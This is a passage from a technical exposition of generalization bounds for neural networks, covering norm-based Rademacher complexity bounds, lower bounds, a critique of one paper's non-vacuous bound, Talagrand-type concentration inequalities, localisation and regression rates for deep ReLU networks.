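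Golowich and colleagues have a factor of 2 where this formula has $\sqrt2$, because they round $e^{z^2/2}$ up to $e^{z^2}$ in one step. Maiale and colleagues use the smaller constant. In the example, $s$ is at most 1/28, so the complexity term is at most $0.0013K$. This looks better than the Frobenius version, but row sums can be much larger than Euclidean norms. A unit that spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels has a row sum 28 times its Euclidean norm.

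### Norms that nobody fixed in advance

Ordinary training imposes no limit on $A$, so applying the theorem requires the same union over classes as for linear predictors. Golowich and colleagues mention this union briefly and suggest doubling the scale at each step.

For ReLU networks one scale is enough. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so any network with norm product $A$ has a version in which every layer has norm $A^{1/L}$. Dividing the last layer by $\gamma$ turns the ramp loss with margin $\gamma$ into the ramp loss with margin 1, so the bound depends only on $A/\gamma$. Apply the theorem to the classes with $A/\gamma\le1.05^k$ for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, with failure probabilities $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every margin $\gamma>0$ at once,

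$$\mathbb P\big(yf(x)\le0\big)\le\hat r_n(f)+\frac{2\cdot1.05^k}{\sqrt n}\big(\sqrt{2\log2\cdot L}+1\big)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)+\log(\pi^2k^2/6)}{2n}},$$

where $A$ is the norm product of the trained network, $\hat r_n(f)$ is its ramp risk at margin $\gamma$, and $k$ is the smallest positive integer with $1.05^k\ge A/\gamma$.

For a trained network with $A/\gamma=27$, $k$ is 68. The complexity term rises from 0.670 to 0.685 and the tail term from 0.006 to 0.011. If the grid doubled at each step, the next class up would be 32 and the complexity term would be 0.79. A fine grid adds very little to the bound because $k$ enters only through its logarithm.

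### Spectral norms and depth

The product of the Frobenius norms can be very large even when no matrix stretches any vector. If every matrix has rank $r$ and all its non-zero singular values equal 1, each spectral norm is 1 and each Frobenius norm is $\sqrt r$. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* concludes that the required sample size grows like $r^L$.

Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a bound in 2017 that avoids this, using covering numbers instead of peeling. In the form that Golowich and colleagues report, and up to constants and logarithms, it reads

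$$R_n(\mathcal F)\lesssim\frac{\prod_l\|W_l\|}{\sqrt n}\bigg(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_l^{\top}\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|}\Big)^{2/3}\bigg)^{3/2}$$

for inputs of length at most 1, where $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows. The product contains spectral norms only. Each ratio is at least 1, however, so the sum contributes a factor of at least $L^{3/2}$. Even with a spectral product of 1, the bound becomes trivial when $L$ reaches the order of $n^{1/3}$, which is about 39 layers for 60,000 examples.

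Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, combines the two norms. Let $S_l\le A_l$ be a limit on the spectral norm of layer $l$, and let $\rho_l$ be the product of $S_k/A_k$ over the first $l$ layers, with $\rho_0=1$. Sellke's bound is

$$R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac{15A}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\rho_0+\rho_1+\dots+\rho_{L-1}} .$$

The sum is at most $L$, which recovers the rate of Golowich and colleagues. If every ratio $S_k/A_k$ is at most some $c<1$, the sum is at most $1/(1-c)$ at any depth.

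Sellke's proof peels the layers in blocks. In the argument above, using an exponential expectation adds the term $tA^2V^2/2$, which comes from the fluctuations of $Z$ after all the layers have been peeled. Sellke stops partway, at layer $l$, and replaces the exponential expectation with an ordinary one. A network made of the first $l$ layers has outputs of size at most $S_1\cdots S_l$, so its supremum fluctuates less than the product of Frobenius norms would imply. Peeling then restarts on the layers below with a new value of $t$. Ending each block roughly where $\rho_l$ has halved gives the constant 15.

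Because of that constant, the bound beats $\sqrt{2\log2\cdot L}+1$ only beyond about 140 layers, even if the sum is 1, its smallest possible value. Sellke expects the product of the ratios to be exponentially small in typical cases, but a classifier's margin limits how small it can be. A network's output on an input of length 1 is at most $S=S_1\cdots S_L$, so the network cannot reach margin $\gamma$ unless $S\ge\gamma$. Then every $\rho_l$ is at least $\gamma/A$, and Sellke's bound is at least $15\sqrt{AL\gamma/n}$. For a fixed norm product and margin, the factor $\sqrt L$ returns, with $\sqrt{A\gamma}$ in place of $A$.

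The table compares the bounds in two extreme cases. Each entry is the factor that multiplies $1/\sqrt n$. The first case is a thin network, with one active unit per layer and all norms equal to 1. In the second, each hidden layer has 100 units whose weight vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, and the last layer's weight vector also has length 1.

| Bound | thin, 3 layers | thin, 100 layers | 100 units, 3 layers | 100 units, 10 layers |
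|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peeling | 4 | $6\times10^{29}$ | 400 | $5\times10^{11}$ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 3.0 | 12.8 | 304 | $5\times10^{9}$ |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, without constants and logarithms | 5.2 | 1,000 | 293 | 2,700 |
| Sellke | 26 | 150 | 1,580 | $2\times10^{10}$ |

Thin networks compute $\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with $\|w\|\le1$ at any depth, so the true complexity of this class is at most $1/\sqrt n$. Golowich and colleagues use the class as a test that a satisfactory theory should pass, and every bound in the table fails it.

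### What no norm bound can avoid

Thin networks also give a lower bound. Every class with norm product $A$ contains the functions $A\,\sigma(\langle q,x\rangle)$ for all unit vectors $q$. For given signs, let $q$ point along $\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i$. Since $\sigma(v)=(v+|v|)/2$,

$$\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(\langle q,x_i\rangle)=\frac12\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\Big\|+\frac12\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,|\langle q,x_i\rangle| .$$

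Reversing all the signs reverses $q$ and leaves the absolute values alone, so the last sum has mean zero. The mean length of $\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i$ is at least $V/\sqrt2$ by an inequality of Khintchine's type. Therefore

$$\frac{A}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\hat R_n(\mathcal F)$$

at every depth and width. The norm product is unavoidable, and the bound of Golowich and colleagues is within a factor of 8.6 of the truth for three layers. In the example with norm 10 per layer, $2\hat R_n/\gamma$ is at least 2.9 for images of length 1 and 0.97 for images of their actual length. No sharper analysis of the output complexity can rescue that case. The complexity of the ramp loss could still be smaller, because the contraction lemma has no converse.

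For row sums, Maiale and colleagues prove a similar lower bound, $Ks/(2\sqrt{2n})$, using networks that reproduce a single input coordinate through the identity $\sigma(v)-\sigma(-v)=v$. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $4\sqrt{L+\log d}$, which is about 12 in the example.

Replacing Frobenius norms by spectral norms altogether costs a power of the width. Golowich and colleagues treat the whole family of Schatten norms, which apply the $q$-norm to the singular values of a matrix; $q=2$ gives the Frobenius norm and $q=\infty$ the spectral norm. If $A_q$ is the product of the limits on the Schatten norms, they find inputs and a loss that changes by at most $1/\gamma$ times the change in the output, such that the complexity is at least a constant times

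$$\frac{A_q\,m^{\max(0,\,1/2-1/q)}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

For the spectral norm the extra factor is $\sqrt m$, or 10 for the example's hidden layers.

One linear layer shows where the $\sqrt m$ factor comes from. Let the inputs be the $m$ coordinate vectors, each appearing $n/m$ times, and let the loss on the $k$-th vector be the $k$-th output. A diagonal matrix with entries $\pm1$ has spectral norm 1 and can match the sign of the sum of the random signs for each group of identical inputs. Each group contributes about $0.8\sqrt{n/m}$, so the complexity is about $0.8\sqrt{m/n}$. If the Frobenius norm were limited to 1, the matrix would have to divide its weight among the groups, and the complexity would be at most $1/\sqrt n$. Beyond one layer, the construction of Golowich and colleagues needs an activation that acts on the whole vector instead of each coordinate, so it does not settle whether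 the factor is unavoidable for ReLU networks with one output.

One bound depends on the weights only through the spectral product $S$. The network's output changes by at most $S$ times the change in its input, and covering all functions with this property gives a complexity of order $S/(\gamma n^{1/d})$. With $d = 784$ inputs and $n = 60{,}000$ examples, the factor $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.99, so the sample size barely reduces the bound.

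### Full size-independence and a slower rate

Golowich and colleagues also remove the factor $\sqrt L$ completely, under a further assumption. Suppose that the spectral norms of the network multiply to at least $\Gamma$. Each ratio $\|W_l\|_F/\|W_l\|$ is at least 1 and all of them together multiply to at most $A/\Gamma$, so among the first $r$ layers at least one has a ratio of at most $(A/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. For large $r$ this is close to 1, which means that the matrix has one dominant singular value. Replacing it by the matrix of rank one that keeps only this singular value changes the output by at most

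$$S\,\sqrt{\frac{4\log(A/\Gamma)}{r}} .$$

With $A/\Gamma=10$ and $r=245$, that is 19% of $S$, the largest possible output.

A layer of rank one passes on a single number. Everything above it is then a function of one variable with a bounded slope, and composing a class with such functions multiplies its complexity by only a power of $\log n$. What remains is the complexity of a network with at most $r$ layers, of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, plus the replacement error, of order $1/\sqrt r$. The two balance at $r=\sqrt n$, and both are then of order $n^{-1/4}$. The complexity is at most of order

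$$\frac A\gamma\,\min\bigg\{\frac{(\log n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\log(A/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\bigg\},$$

with each logarithm replaced by 1 if it is smaller.

Because the bound takes the minimum of the two terms, the depth-independent term never makes it larger. For 60,000 examples, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.064, and halving it takes sixteen times as many examples. At this sample size, the depth-independent term with its logarithmic factor is smaller than $\sqrt{L/n}$ only beyond about 9,000 layers, ignoring constants and $\log(A/\Gamma)$. The assumption that $A$ stays bounded as the depth grows is also demanding, as Golowich and colleagues acknowledge. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, the bound grows like $2^L$.

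### Low rank, distance from initialisation and paths

Recent work looks for other measures of size that stay small in the networks that training produces. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* uses Schatten quasi-norms with an exponent $q$ between 0 and 2. As $q$ tends to 0, the sum of the $q$-th powers of the singular values tends to the rank. The bound on the gap has the form $\sqrt{(L/n)\sum_lT_l}$, up to logarithms, where layer $l$ contributes

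$$T_l=S^{\frac{2q}{q+2}}\Big(\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i(W_l)^q}{\|W_l\|^q}\Big)^{\frac2{q+2}}(m_l+m_{l-1})^{1+\frac q{q+2}} .$$

Here $\sigma_i(W_l)$ are the singular values, $m_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$ (with $m_0$ the number of inputs) and $S$ is the spectral product. $S$ enters with exponent 1 at $q=2$ and only through logarithms at $q=0$, where the required sample size is of order $mrL^2$ for matrices of rank $r$. The bound holds for all choices of $q$ at once, and $q$ can differ between layers.

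If both hidden matrices of the example had rank 10, the sum $L\sum_lT_l$ at $q=0$ would be about 33,000, and the square root of its ratio to 60,000 would be 0.74. The corresponding figure for all the parameters is 2.1. Both figures omit constants. Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, gives some reason to expect low rank. In a linear network with $L$ layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ is $L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$. With ten layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 0.4 times as much to this sum as a singular value of 1, so the penalty is smaller for a few nonzero singular values than for many small ones.

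Another line of work measures how far the weights have moved. Initial weights are independent of the training data, so a class centred on them is fixed in advance and the basic theorem applies. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with two layers. Let $w_j$ be the weight vector of hidden unit $j$, $w_j^0$ its initial value and $v_j$ the unit's output weight. Their path norm is $\kappa=\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|$. Their bound on the complexity is of order

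$$\frac{\|v\|}n\Big(\sum_{j,i}\sigma(\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa}n\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

with a factor that is logarithmic in the width. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\kappa$ is at most the Frobenius norm of the change times $\|v\|$. It can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, for example if all output weights are $1/\sqrt m$ and only one hidden unit has moved.

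The usual peeling step fails because rescaling a unit no longer keeps it in the class. Lei and Xie instead group the hidden units by how far they have moved, using shells whose radius doubles from one to the next. Within a shell, they divide each unit's change in output by the distance moved, and this normalised change has a complexity of order $1/\sqrt n$ for inputs of length 1. The resulting bound depends on the number of shells and units only through a logarithm. For ReLU units, they also prove a lower bound that matches it up to this logarithm.

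Lei and Xie state that the term in their bound involving the initial weights does not increase with the width $m$ under Kaiming initialisation. That is correct if the initial weights have variance $2/m$. With the other common convention, variance $2/d$ for $d$ inputs, the inner sum grows in proportion to $m/d$, which multiplies the term by about 16 at the largest width they test. They train networks with up to 262,144 hidden units to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 13,007 images, and networks with up to half that width to tell aeroplanes from cars. They report bounds below 1, although the largest network has about 269 million parameters.

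The path norm of a deeper network is the sum, over all paths from the first hidden layer to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) use this norm to define a family of function spaces. The unit ball for $L$ layers consists of all combinations $\sum_kv_k\,\sigma(f_k)$ with $\sum_k|v_k|\le1$, where each $f_k$ is in the unit ball for $L-1$ layers, and the limits of these combinations. For activations without the ReLU's scaling property, they allow every rescaled version $\sigma(st)/s$ with $s>0$ in place of $\sigma(t)$, which extends the theory to functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They show that in many cases the Rademacher complexity of these balls grows only mildly with depth.

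Path norms are also related to weight decay, which penalizes the sum $Q$ of all squared weights. The path norm of a ReLU network is at most $(Q/L)^{L/2}$ if the weight vectors of the first layer have length at most 1. The norm product satisfies the same bound without that condition, so on the example network $Q\le27$ gives $A\le27$, and $Q\le300$ gives $A\le1{,}000$.

For inputs with a single coordinate, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that any function computed by a deep ReLU network with path norm $c$ can also be computed by a two-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, with path norm at most a constant multiple of $c$. The constant doesn't depend on depth. This explains why a moderate bound on the path norm rules out the digit-reading networks used in the VC lower bound. The function that reads the last of $Q$ digits flips about $2^Q$ times on an interval of length 1, so its slope changes by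 a total of order $4^Q$. For two-layer networks this total is essentially the path norm. With 20 digits, the path norm is therefore of order $10^{12}$ at any depth.

### A claim of non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, claims to remove the dependence on depth for several common activations and to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks from Rademacher complexity. The argument works for activations that are odd functions up to a constant, such as the sigmoid. Negating a unit's weights negates its output up to that constant, so the class contains the negative of each unit, and the absolute value in the peeling step adds no factor of 2. The complexity is at most a product of row sums, each multiplied by the largest slope of the activation, which is $1/4$ for the sigmoid.

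For the ReLU, Truong writes $\sigma(h)=(h+|h|)/2$ and adds the functions $|h|$ to the class, which again gives a factor of 1. The next step must remove the matrix $W$ from $h=Wf$, where $f$ is the output of the layer below. Truong's lemma for matrices does this for $Wf$ but does not apply to $|Wf|$, and the usual way to handle an absolute value introduces the factor of 2 that Truong is trying to avoid. The claim of depth-independence for ReLU networks is therefore unproved.

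The experiment uses sigmoid units, so this gap does not affect it. Truong trains a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer to tell zeros from ones on 12,665 MNIST images. Truong calculates a complexity of 0.00504 and, at margin 0.5 and 95% confidence, an upper bound of 0.12062 on the error rate, compared with a test error of 0.00095. With two classes, the bound multiplies the complexity by 16, which gives 0.081, and the tail terms add 0.033. That leaves 0.007 for the share of training images with margin at most 0.5.

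These numbers are inconsistent. The factor for the input layer is $\sqrt{785/12{,}665}=0.249$, so the three layer factors multiply to 0.020. Any output can change by at most that product when every pixel changes by at most 1. With pixels between $-1$ and 1, as the theorem assumes, each output can therefore differ by at most 0.04 between two images, and the difference of the two outputs can vary by at most 0.08. A margin above 0.5 on both a zero and a one requires that difference to vary by more than 1. All images of at least one digit would therefore have margin 0.5 or less, and they make up at least 47% of the training set, not 0.7%.

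The formula for the second convolutional layer is a probable cause. It sums the nine weights of a single $3\times3$ kernel, but in a standard network each filter in that layer has a separate kernel for each of the 32 input channels, and the row sum should include all 32 kernels. If the omission understates the layer's factor by a factor of 32, the complexity term is 2.6 instead of 0.081 and the bound is vacuous. Truong also treats the norms of the trained weights as if they had been fixed in advance. A union bound over a grid of norms for the three layers would repair this and add a few hundredths to the bound.

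The first step of the bound is looser than necessary. Truong replaces the largest of 785 coordinates by their Euclidean norm, which gives a factor of $\sqrt{785}=28$. Applying Massart's lemma to the coordinates and their negatives gives $\sqrt{2\log1570}=3.8$ instead, which reduces the 2.6 to 0.35. A bound below 1 for telling zeros from ones remains plausible, though 0.35 is still several hundred times the test error.

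## Tail bounds that use the variance, and faster rates in regression

The tail term in the basic theorem, which comes from McDiarmid's inequality, is 0.0062 in the example for every class because it depends only on the range of the loss. Michel Talagrand published an inequality in 1996 showing that the uniform deviation $Z_n$ stays closer to its mean if every loss in the class also has a small variance. Using this inequality reduces the tail term only slightly. It is more useful as a step in proving that the excess risk of a trained network can fall like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

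### Talagrand's inequality with constants

Let $v$ be the largest variance that the loss of any one network in the class has. Talagrand did not specify the constants in his inequality. Olivier Bousquet found sharp ones in 2002. For independent examples from one distribution and losses in $[0,b]$, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

$$Z_n\le\mathbb EZ_n+\sqrt{\frac{2x\,(v+2b\,\mathbb EZ_n)}{n}}+\frac{bx}{3n}.$$

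Thierry Klein and Emmanuel Rio proved the matching result for the lower tail in 2005. With probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

$$Z_n\ge\mathbb EZ_n-\sqrt{\frac{2x\,(v+2b\,\mathbb EZ_n)}{n}}-\frac{bx}{n}.$$

The same upper bound holds for the one-sided deviation $Z_n^+$. For a class with a single network, $\mathbb EZ_n^+=0$ and the bound reduces to Bernstein's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's inequality by using the variance. The term $2b\,\mathbb EZ_n$ comes from taking a supremum over the class.

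With $n=60{,}000$, $b=1$ and a failure probability of 1%, $x$ is 4.6. If $v=0.01$ and the mean is negligible, the tail term is 0.0013, about a fifth of McDiarmid's 0.0062. It rises to 0.0022 when $\mathbb EZ_n=0.01$ and to 0.0041 when $\mathbb EZ_n=0.05$. Above roughly $\mathbb EZ_n=0.12$, McDiarmid's inequality gives the smaller term, but the tail hardly matters there because the mean is about twenty times larger.

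The two constant classifiers from the basic theorem are a best case for using the variance. If 2% of the images have the label $-1$, both losses have variance 0.0196 and the mean of $Z_n$ is about 0.0005. Adding the tail term to the mean gives a bound of 0.0023 with Bousquet's inequality and 0.0067 with McDiarmid's. The actual 99th percentile of $Z_n$ is 0.0015.

For losses in $[0,1]$ one can also avoid the term with the mean. Panchenko (2001), in *A note on Talagrand's concentration inequality for empirical processes*, measures deviations of $Z_n^+$ from its median. If every network's mean squared loss is at most $w$, then $Z_n^+$ exceeds its median by more than

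$$2\max\Big(\frac{1.12\,u}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{1.12\,u\,w}{n}}\Big)$$

with probability at most $2e^{-u}$, and the same holds below the median. For $w=0.01$ and a failure probability of 1%, the deviation is 0.0020 however large the median is. The catch is that the mean squared loss can be much larger than the variance. A loss that always equals one half has variance 0 and mean square 0.25.

Some methods need a bound on the lower tail because they rely on the size of the supremum, not only on an upper limit. In *Optimal model selection in density estimation*, Lerasle (2009) chooses among statistical models by adding a penalty to each model's training loss. The right penalty is about twice the mean of the square of such a supremum. Lerasle bounds both tails of the squared supremum because a penalty that is right on average can fail if the supremum is often far above or below its mean.

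### The entropy method

Talagrand's own proof is long. Ledoux (2019), in *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella*, gives a shorter one based on the entropy of a positive random variable $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y)=\mathbb E[Y\log Y]-\mathbb E[Y]\log\mathbb E[Y].$$

Entropy is zero for a constant and grows as $Y$ spreads out. Let $Z=nZ_n$, and let $H(\lambda)=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}$. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, $H(\lambda)$ tends to $\mathbb EZ$, and differentiating gives

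$$H'(\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(e^{\lambda Z})}{\lambda^2\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}} .$$

If the right side is at most a constant $a$, then $H(\lambda)\le\mathbb EZ+a\lambda$, so $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb EZ)}\le e^{a\lambda^2}$. Markov's inequality then gives a tail bound like that of a normal variable, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Deriving a tail bound from an entropy bound in this way is called the Herbst argument.

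Because the examples are independent, the entropy of $e^{\lambda Z}$ is at most the expected sum of $n$ terms, where the $i$-th term is the entropy with every example except $z_i$ held fixed. Let $Z_i'$ be the value of $Z$ after an independent copy $z_i'$ replaces $z_i$. The $i$-th term is then at most $\lambda^2$ times the expected value of $(Z-Z_i')^2e^{\lambda Z}\mathbf{1}\{Z\ge Z_i'\}$, with the other examples still fixed.

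Let $g$ be the centred loss, or its negative, that attains the supremum for the original sample. Replacing $z_i$ lowers $Z$ by at most $g(z_i)-g(z_i')$, so the squared decreases add up to at most the largest value of $\sum_i(g(z_i)-g(z_i'))^2$ over the class. For any one network, the expected value of this sum is $2n$ times the variance of its loss. McDiarmid's inequality instead uses a worst-case change of $b$ for every example, which gives $nb^2$.

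The remaining difficulty is that the largest sum of squares is itself random and may be big when $Z$ is big. Ledoux first treats suprema of sums of functions with values between 0 and 1. If $W$ is such a supremum, then $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda W}\le e^{\mathbb E[W](e^\lambda-1)}$ for $\lambda\ge0$. The right side is exactly the value for a Poisson variable with the same mean. Applying this to the sum of squares gives, for centred losses in $[-1,1]$,

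$$\mathbb P\big(|Z-\mathbb EZ|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\min\Big\{\frac t{16},\frac{t^2}{80V}\Big\}\Big),$$

where $V$ is the expected value of the largest sum of squares.

The standard way to bound $V$ is to symmetrise, apply the contraction lemma to $t^2$, and reverse the symmetrisation. Each step contributes a factor of 2, so $V\le nv+8b\,\mathbb EZ$. Ledoux's closing remark puts the factor of 8 on the variance term instead, but that version fails for large classes of functions that are nearly always zero.

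The quantity $t^2/(80V)$ describes the Gaussian part of the tail, which covers deviations up to about $5V$. Larger deviations behave like those of a Poisson variable, which counts rare events. To show this, Ledoux splits each function at a threshold, uses the Gaussian bound for the small values and the Poisson bound for the large ones, and obtains a tail bound of order $\exp(-\frac t{300}\log(1+\frac tV))$.

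A Gaussian tail bound based on the variance cannot hold at every scale. A classifier with an error rate of 1 in 60,000 makes one error on average in a sample of 60,000 images. It makes five or more with probability 0.37%, compared with 0.003% for a normal variable with the same mean and variance. The term $bx/(3n)$ in Bousquet's inequality accounts for this heavier tail. In the example, it exceeds the square-root term only if $v+2b\,\mathbb EZ_n$ is below about 0.000004.

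The constants determine whether these bounds are useful at practical sample sizes. With $v=0.01$ and a negligible mean, the bound with the constant 80 gives a two-sided tail term of 0.0084, which is worse than McDiarmid's 0.0066. Ledoux aims for a simple argument and leaves sharp constants to others. Bousquet's constant under the square root is the best possible, because it matches the central limit theorem when the class contains a single network.

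### Localisation

Bousquet's inequality does not improve on McDiarmid's for the whole class of example networks, because the class contains a network that always outputs 1. If the labels are balanced, this network is wrong on half of the images, so its 0–1 loss has variance $\frac14$, the largest possible value. At $v=\frac14$, Bousquet's tail term is never smaller than McDiarmid's. A variance bound of $v=0.01$ holds only if every network in the class has an error rate of about 1% or less, or about 99% or more.

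But an empirical risk minimiser should not end up near the constant network, so localisation bounds the deviation only over networks whose population risk is close to the best. This smaller class is unknown, but the population risk defines it independently of the sample, so the theorems apply to it.

Let $f^*$ be the best predictor, and write $e(f)=r(f)-r(f^*)$ for the excess risk of $f$. Suppose the variance of the excess loss, $\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(f^*(x),y)$, is at most a constant times $e(f)$. This holds for the 0–1 loss if $f^*$ never errs, because the excess loss is then 0 or 1 and its variance is at most its mean. It also holds for squared loss with bounded outputs and targets when $f^*(x)$ is the mean of $y$ given $x$, because the absolute value of the excess loss is then at most a constant times $|f(x)-f^*(x)|$, and $e(f)=\mathbb E(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$.

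The deviation of the excess loss over the functions with $e(f)\le\rho$ is simple to bound when the class is linear in $p$ fixed features. Suppose that the features $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_p$ are uncorrelated with mean square 1. The differences $f-f^*$ with mean square at most $\rho$ are then the sums $\sum_ja_j\varphi_j$ whose coefficient vector has length at most $\sqrt\rho$. The largest signed average over these differences is $\sqrt\rho$ times the length of the vector $\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i\varphi(x_i)$, which has mean at most $\sqrt{p/n}$. The local complexity is therefore at most $\sqrt{\rho p/n}$.

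If $f^*$ belongs to the class, the training loss of $\hat f$ is no larger than that of $f^*$. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is then at most the deviation of its excess loss. Knowing that $e(\hat f)\le\rho$ thus implies, up to constants, that $e(\hat f)\le\sqrt{\rho p/n}$, and one can use the better bound as the new $\rho$. For a single unit with 785 parameters and 60,000 images, starting from $\rho=1$, the successive values are 0.114, 0.039, 0.022 and 0.017. They converge to the solution of

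$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\rho p}n},\qquad\text{which is}\qquad \rho=\frac pn=0.013 .$$

Without localisation the argument stops at the first step, with $\sqrt{p/n}=0.114$.

A rigorous proof handles all the steps at once by dividing the class into shells, in which $e(f)$ lies between $\rho/2$ and $\rho$ for $\rho=1,\frac12,\frac14$ and so on, and applying Bousquet's inequality to each. If $\hat f$ lies in a given shell, then $\rho/2$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\rho p/n}$, so $\rho$ is at most a constant times $p/n$. This rules out every shell with larger $\rho$, and the union bound over the shells adds only a term of order $\log\log n$.

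Fast rates are consistent with the central limit theorem. The theorem keeps $Z_n$ from shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but the error in comparing two networks on the same sample does shrink faster. Suppose two classifiers have error rates near 5% and disagree on 0.5% of images. On 60,000 images, each classifier's measured error rate has a standard deviation of 0.0009, but the difference between the two has a standard deviation of at most 0.0003, because images on which the classifiers agree contribute nothing to the difference. A fast rate thus shows that $\hat f$ is almost as good as $f^*$, while the value of the risk stays uncertain to order $1/\sqrt n$.

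Unlike the bound on $Z_n$, the localised bound holds only for a network that nearly minimises the training loss. Its faster rate is an improvement only if $p$ is smaller than $n$. The example network has $p/n=1.5$, so localisation does not improve its bound at 60,000 images. If we use the count $pL\log p$ and ignore constants, guaranteeing a bound of 0.1 takes about 30 million images with localisation and 300 million without it.

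### Regression with ReLU networks

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, carry out this argument for deep ReLU networks. They want to estimate a function $f^*$ of $d$ variables from $n$ independent examples. The inputs lie in $[-1,1]^d$ and have a continuous distribution. The targets and $f^*$ are at most $M$ in absolute value, which rules out unbounded noise. The partial derivatives of $f^*$ up to order $\beta$ are at most 1. The loss must change by at most a constant times the change in the output, and for some constants $c_1,c_2>0$ it must satisfy

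$$c_1\,\mathbb E(f-f^*)^2\le r(f)-r(f^*)\le c_2\,\mathbb E(f-f^*)^2 .$$

The two conditions on the loss bound the variance of the excess loss by a multiple of its mean. Half the squared error meets them with $c_1=c_2=\frac12$. Farrell and colleagues bound its slope by $M$, but the bound should be $3M$ because they allow outputs up to $2M$. This error affects only the constant in their result. Logistic regression also meets the conditions, but its target $f^*$ is the log-odds of the label, so requiring $|f^*|\le M$ excludes inputs whose label is nearly certain.

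The estimator $\hat f$ minimises the training loss over all fully connected networks of a given size whose outputs stay within $2M$. The weights have no limit. If the width is of order $n^{d/(2(\beta+d))}\log^2n$ and the depth of order $\log n$, then for large enough $n$

$$\mathbb E(\hat f-f^*)^2\le C\Big(n^{-\frac\beta{\beta+d}}\log^8n+\frac{\log\log n}n\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\exp(-n^{d/(\beta+d)}\log^8n)$. The expectation is over a fresh input, and $C$ does not depend on $n$. The same bound holds for the average of $(\hat f-f^*)^2$ over the training inputs.

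The proof starts from the best approximation to $f^*$ within the class, since $f^*$ itself is not a network. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error of this approximation at any input. Because the expected excess loss is at most $c_2$ times the squared distance, the approximation adds only $\epsilon^2$ to the risk. For the remaining term, Farrell and colleagues use a form of Talagrand's inequality that contains the variance, and they apply Dudley's integral only up to the radius of the current shell. The integral involves the pseudodimension, which is at most of order $pL\log p$. One further step shows that distances measured on the sample are at most twice the distances over the whole distribution, because Dudley's integral uses the former and the shells use the latter. For any architecture, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, the result is

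$$\mathbb E(\hat f-f^*)^2\le C\Big(\frac{pL\log p}n\log n+\frac{\log\log n+x}n+\epsilon^2\Big).$$

The $\log\log n$ term comes from the union bound over the shells. With 60,000 examples and $M=1$, there are only seven shells. The failure probability in the theorem for fully connected networks comes from choosing $x=n^{d/(\beta+d)}\log^8n$. This choice makes $x/n$ equal to the leading term, so the failure probability is exponentially small and the rate does not change.

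The width and depth are chosen to balance the complexity term against the squared approximation error $\epsilon^2$. Dmitry Yarotsky's construction reaches error $\epsilon$ with about $\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, but some of its connections skip layers. To fit it into a fully connected network, Farrell and colleagues add units that pass values forward, which makes the width about $\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ and the number of parameters about $\epsilon^{-2d/\beta}$. Setting $\epsilon^{-2d/\beta}/n$ equal to $\epsilon^2$ gives $\epsilon=n^{-\beta/(2(\beta+d))}$, which gives the theorem.

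For four input variables, the table gives the power of $1/n$ at which the squared error falls, ignoring logarithmic factors. The top row is the rate that a plain uniform deviation bound would give for the same networks, and the row below it is the rate from the theorem.

| Method | General exponent | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no localisation | $\beta/(2\beta+d)$ | 1/6 | 1/3 |
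| Fully connected, localised | $\beta/(\beta+d)$ | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Yarotsky's architecture, localised | $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fixed width $2d+10$, localised | $2/(2+d)$ | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a better exponent than $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$. The gap in the second row comes from the wasteful embedding, not the tail bound. A better approximation result for fully connected networks would close it without changing the rest of the proof. Farrell and colleagues regard the last two rows as mainly of theoretical interest.

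The theorem gives a rate but no usable number at ordinary sample sizes. At $n=60{,}000$, the factor $\log^8 n$ is about 200 million. The proof also requires $n$ to exceed the pseudodimension, which happens only beyond roughly $10^{24}$ examples when $\beta=d$ and all constants are set to 1.

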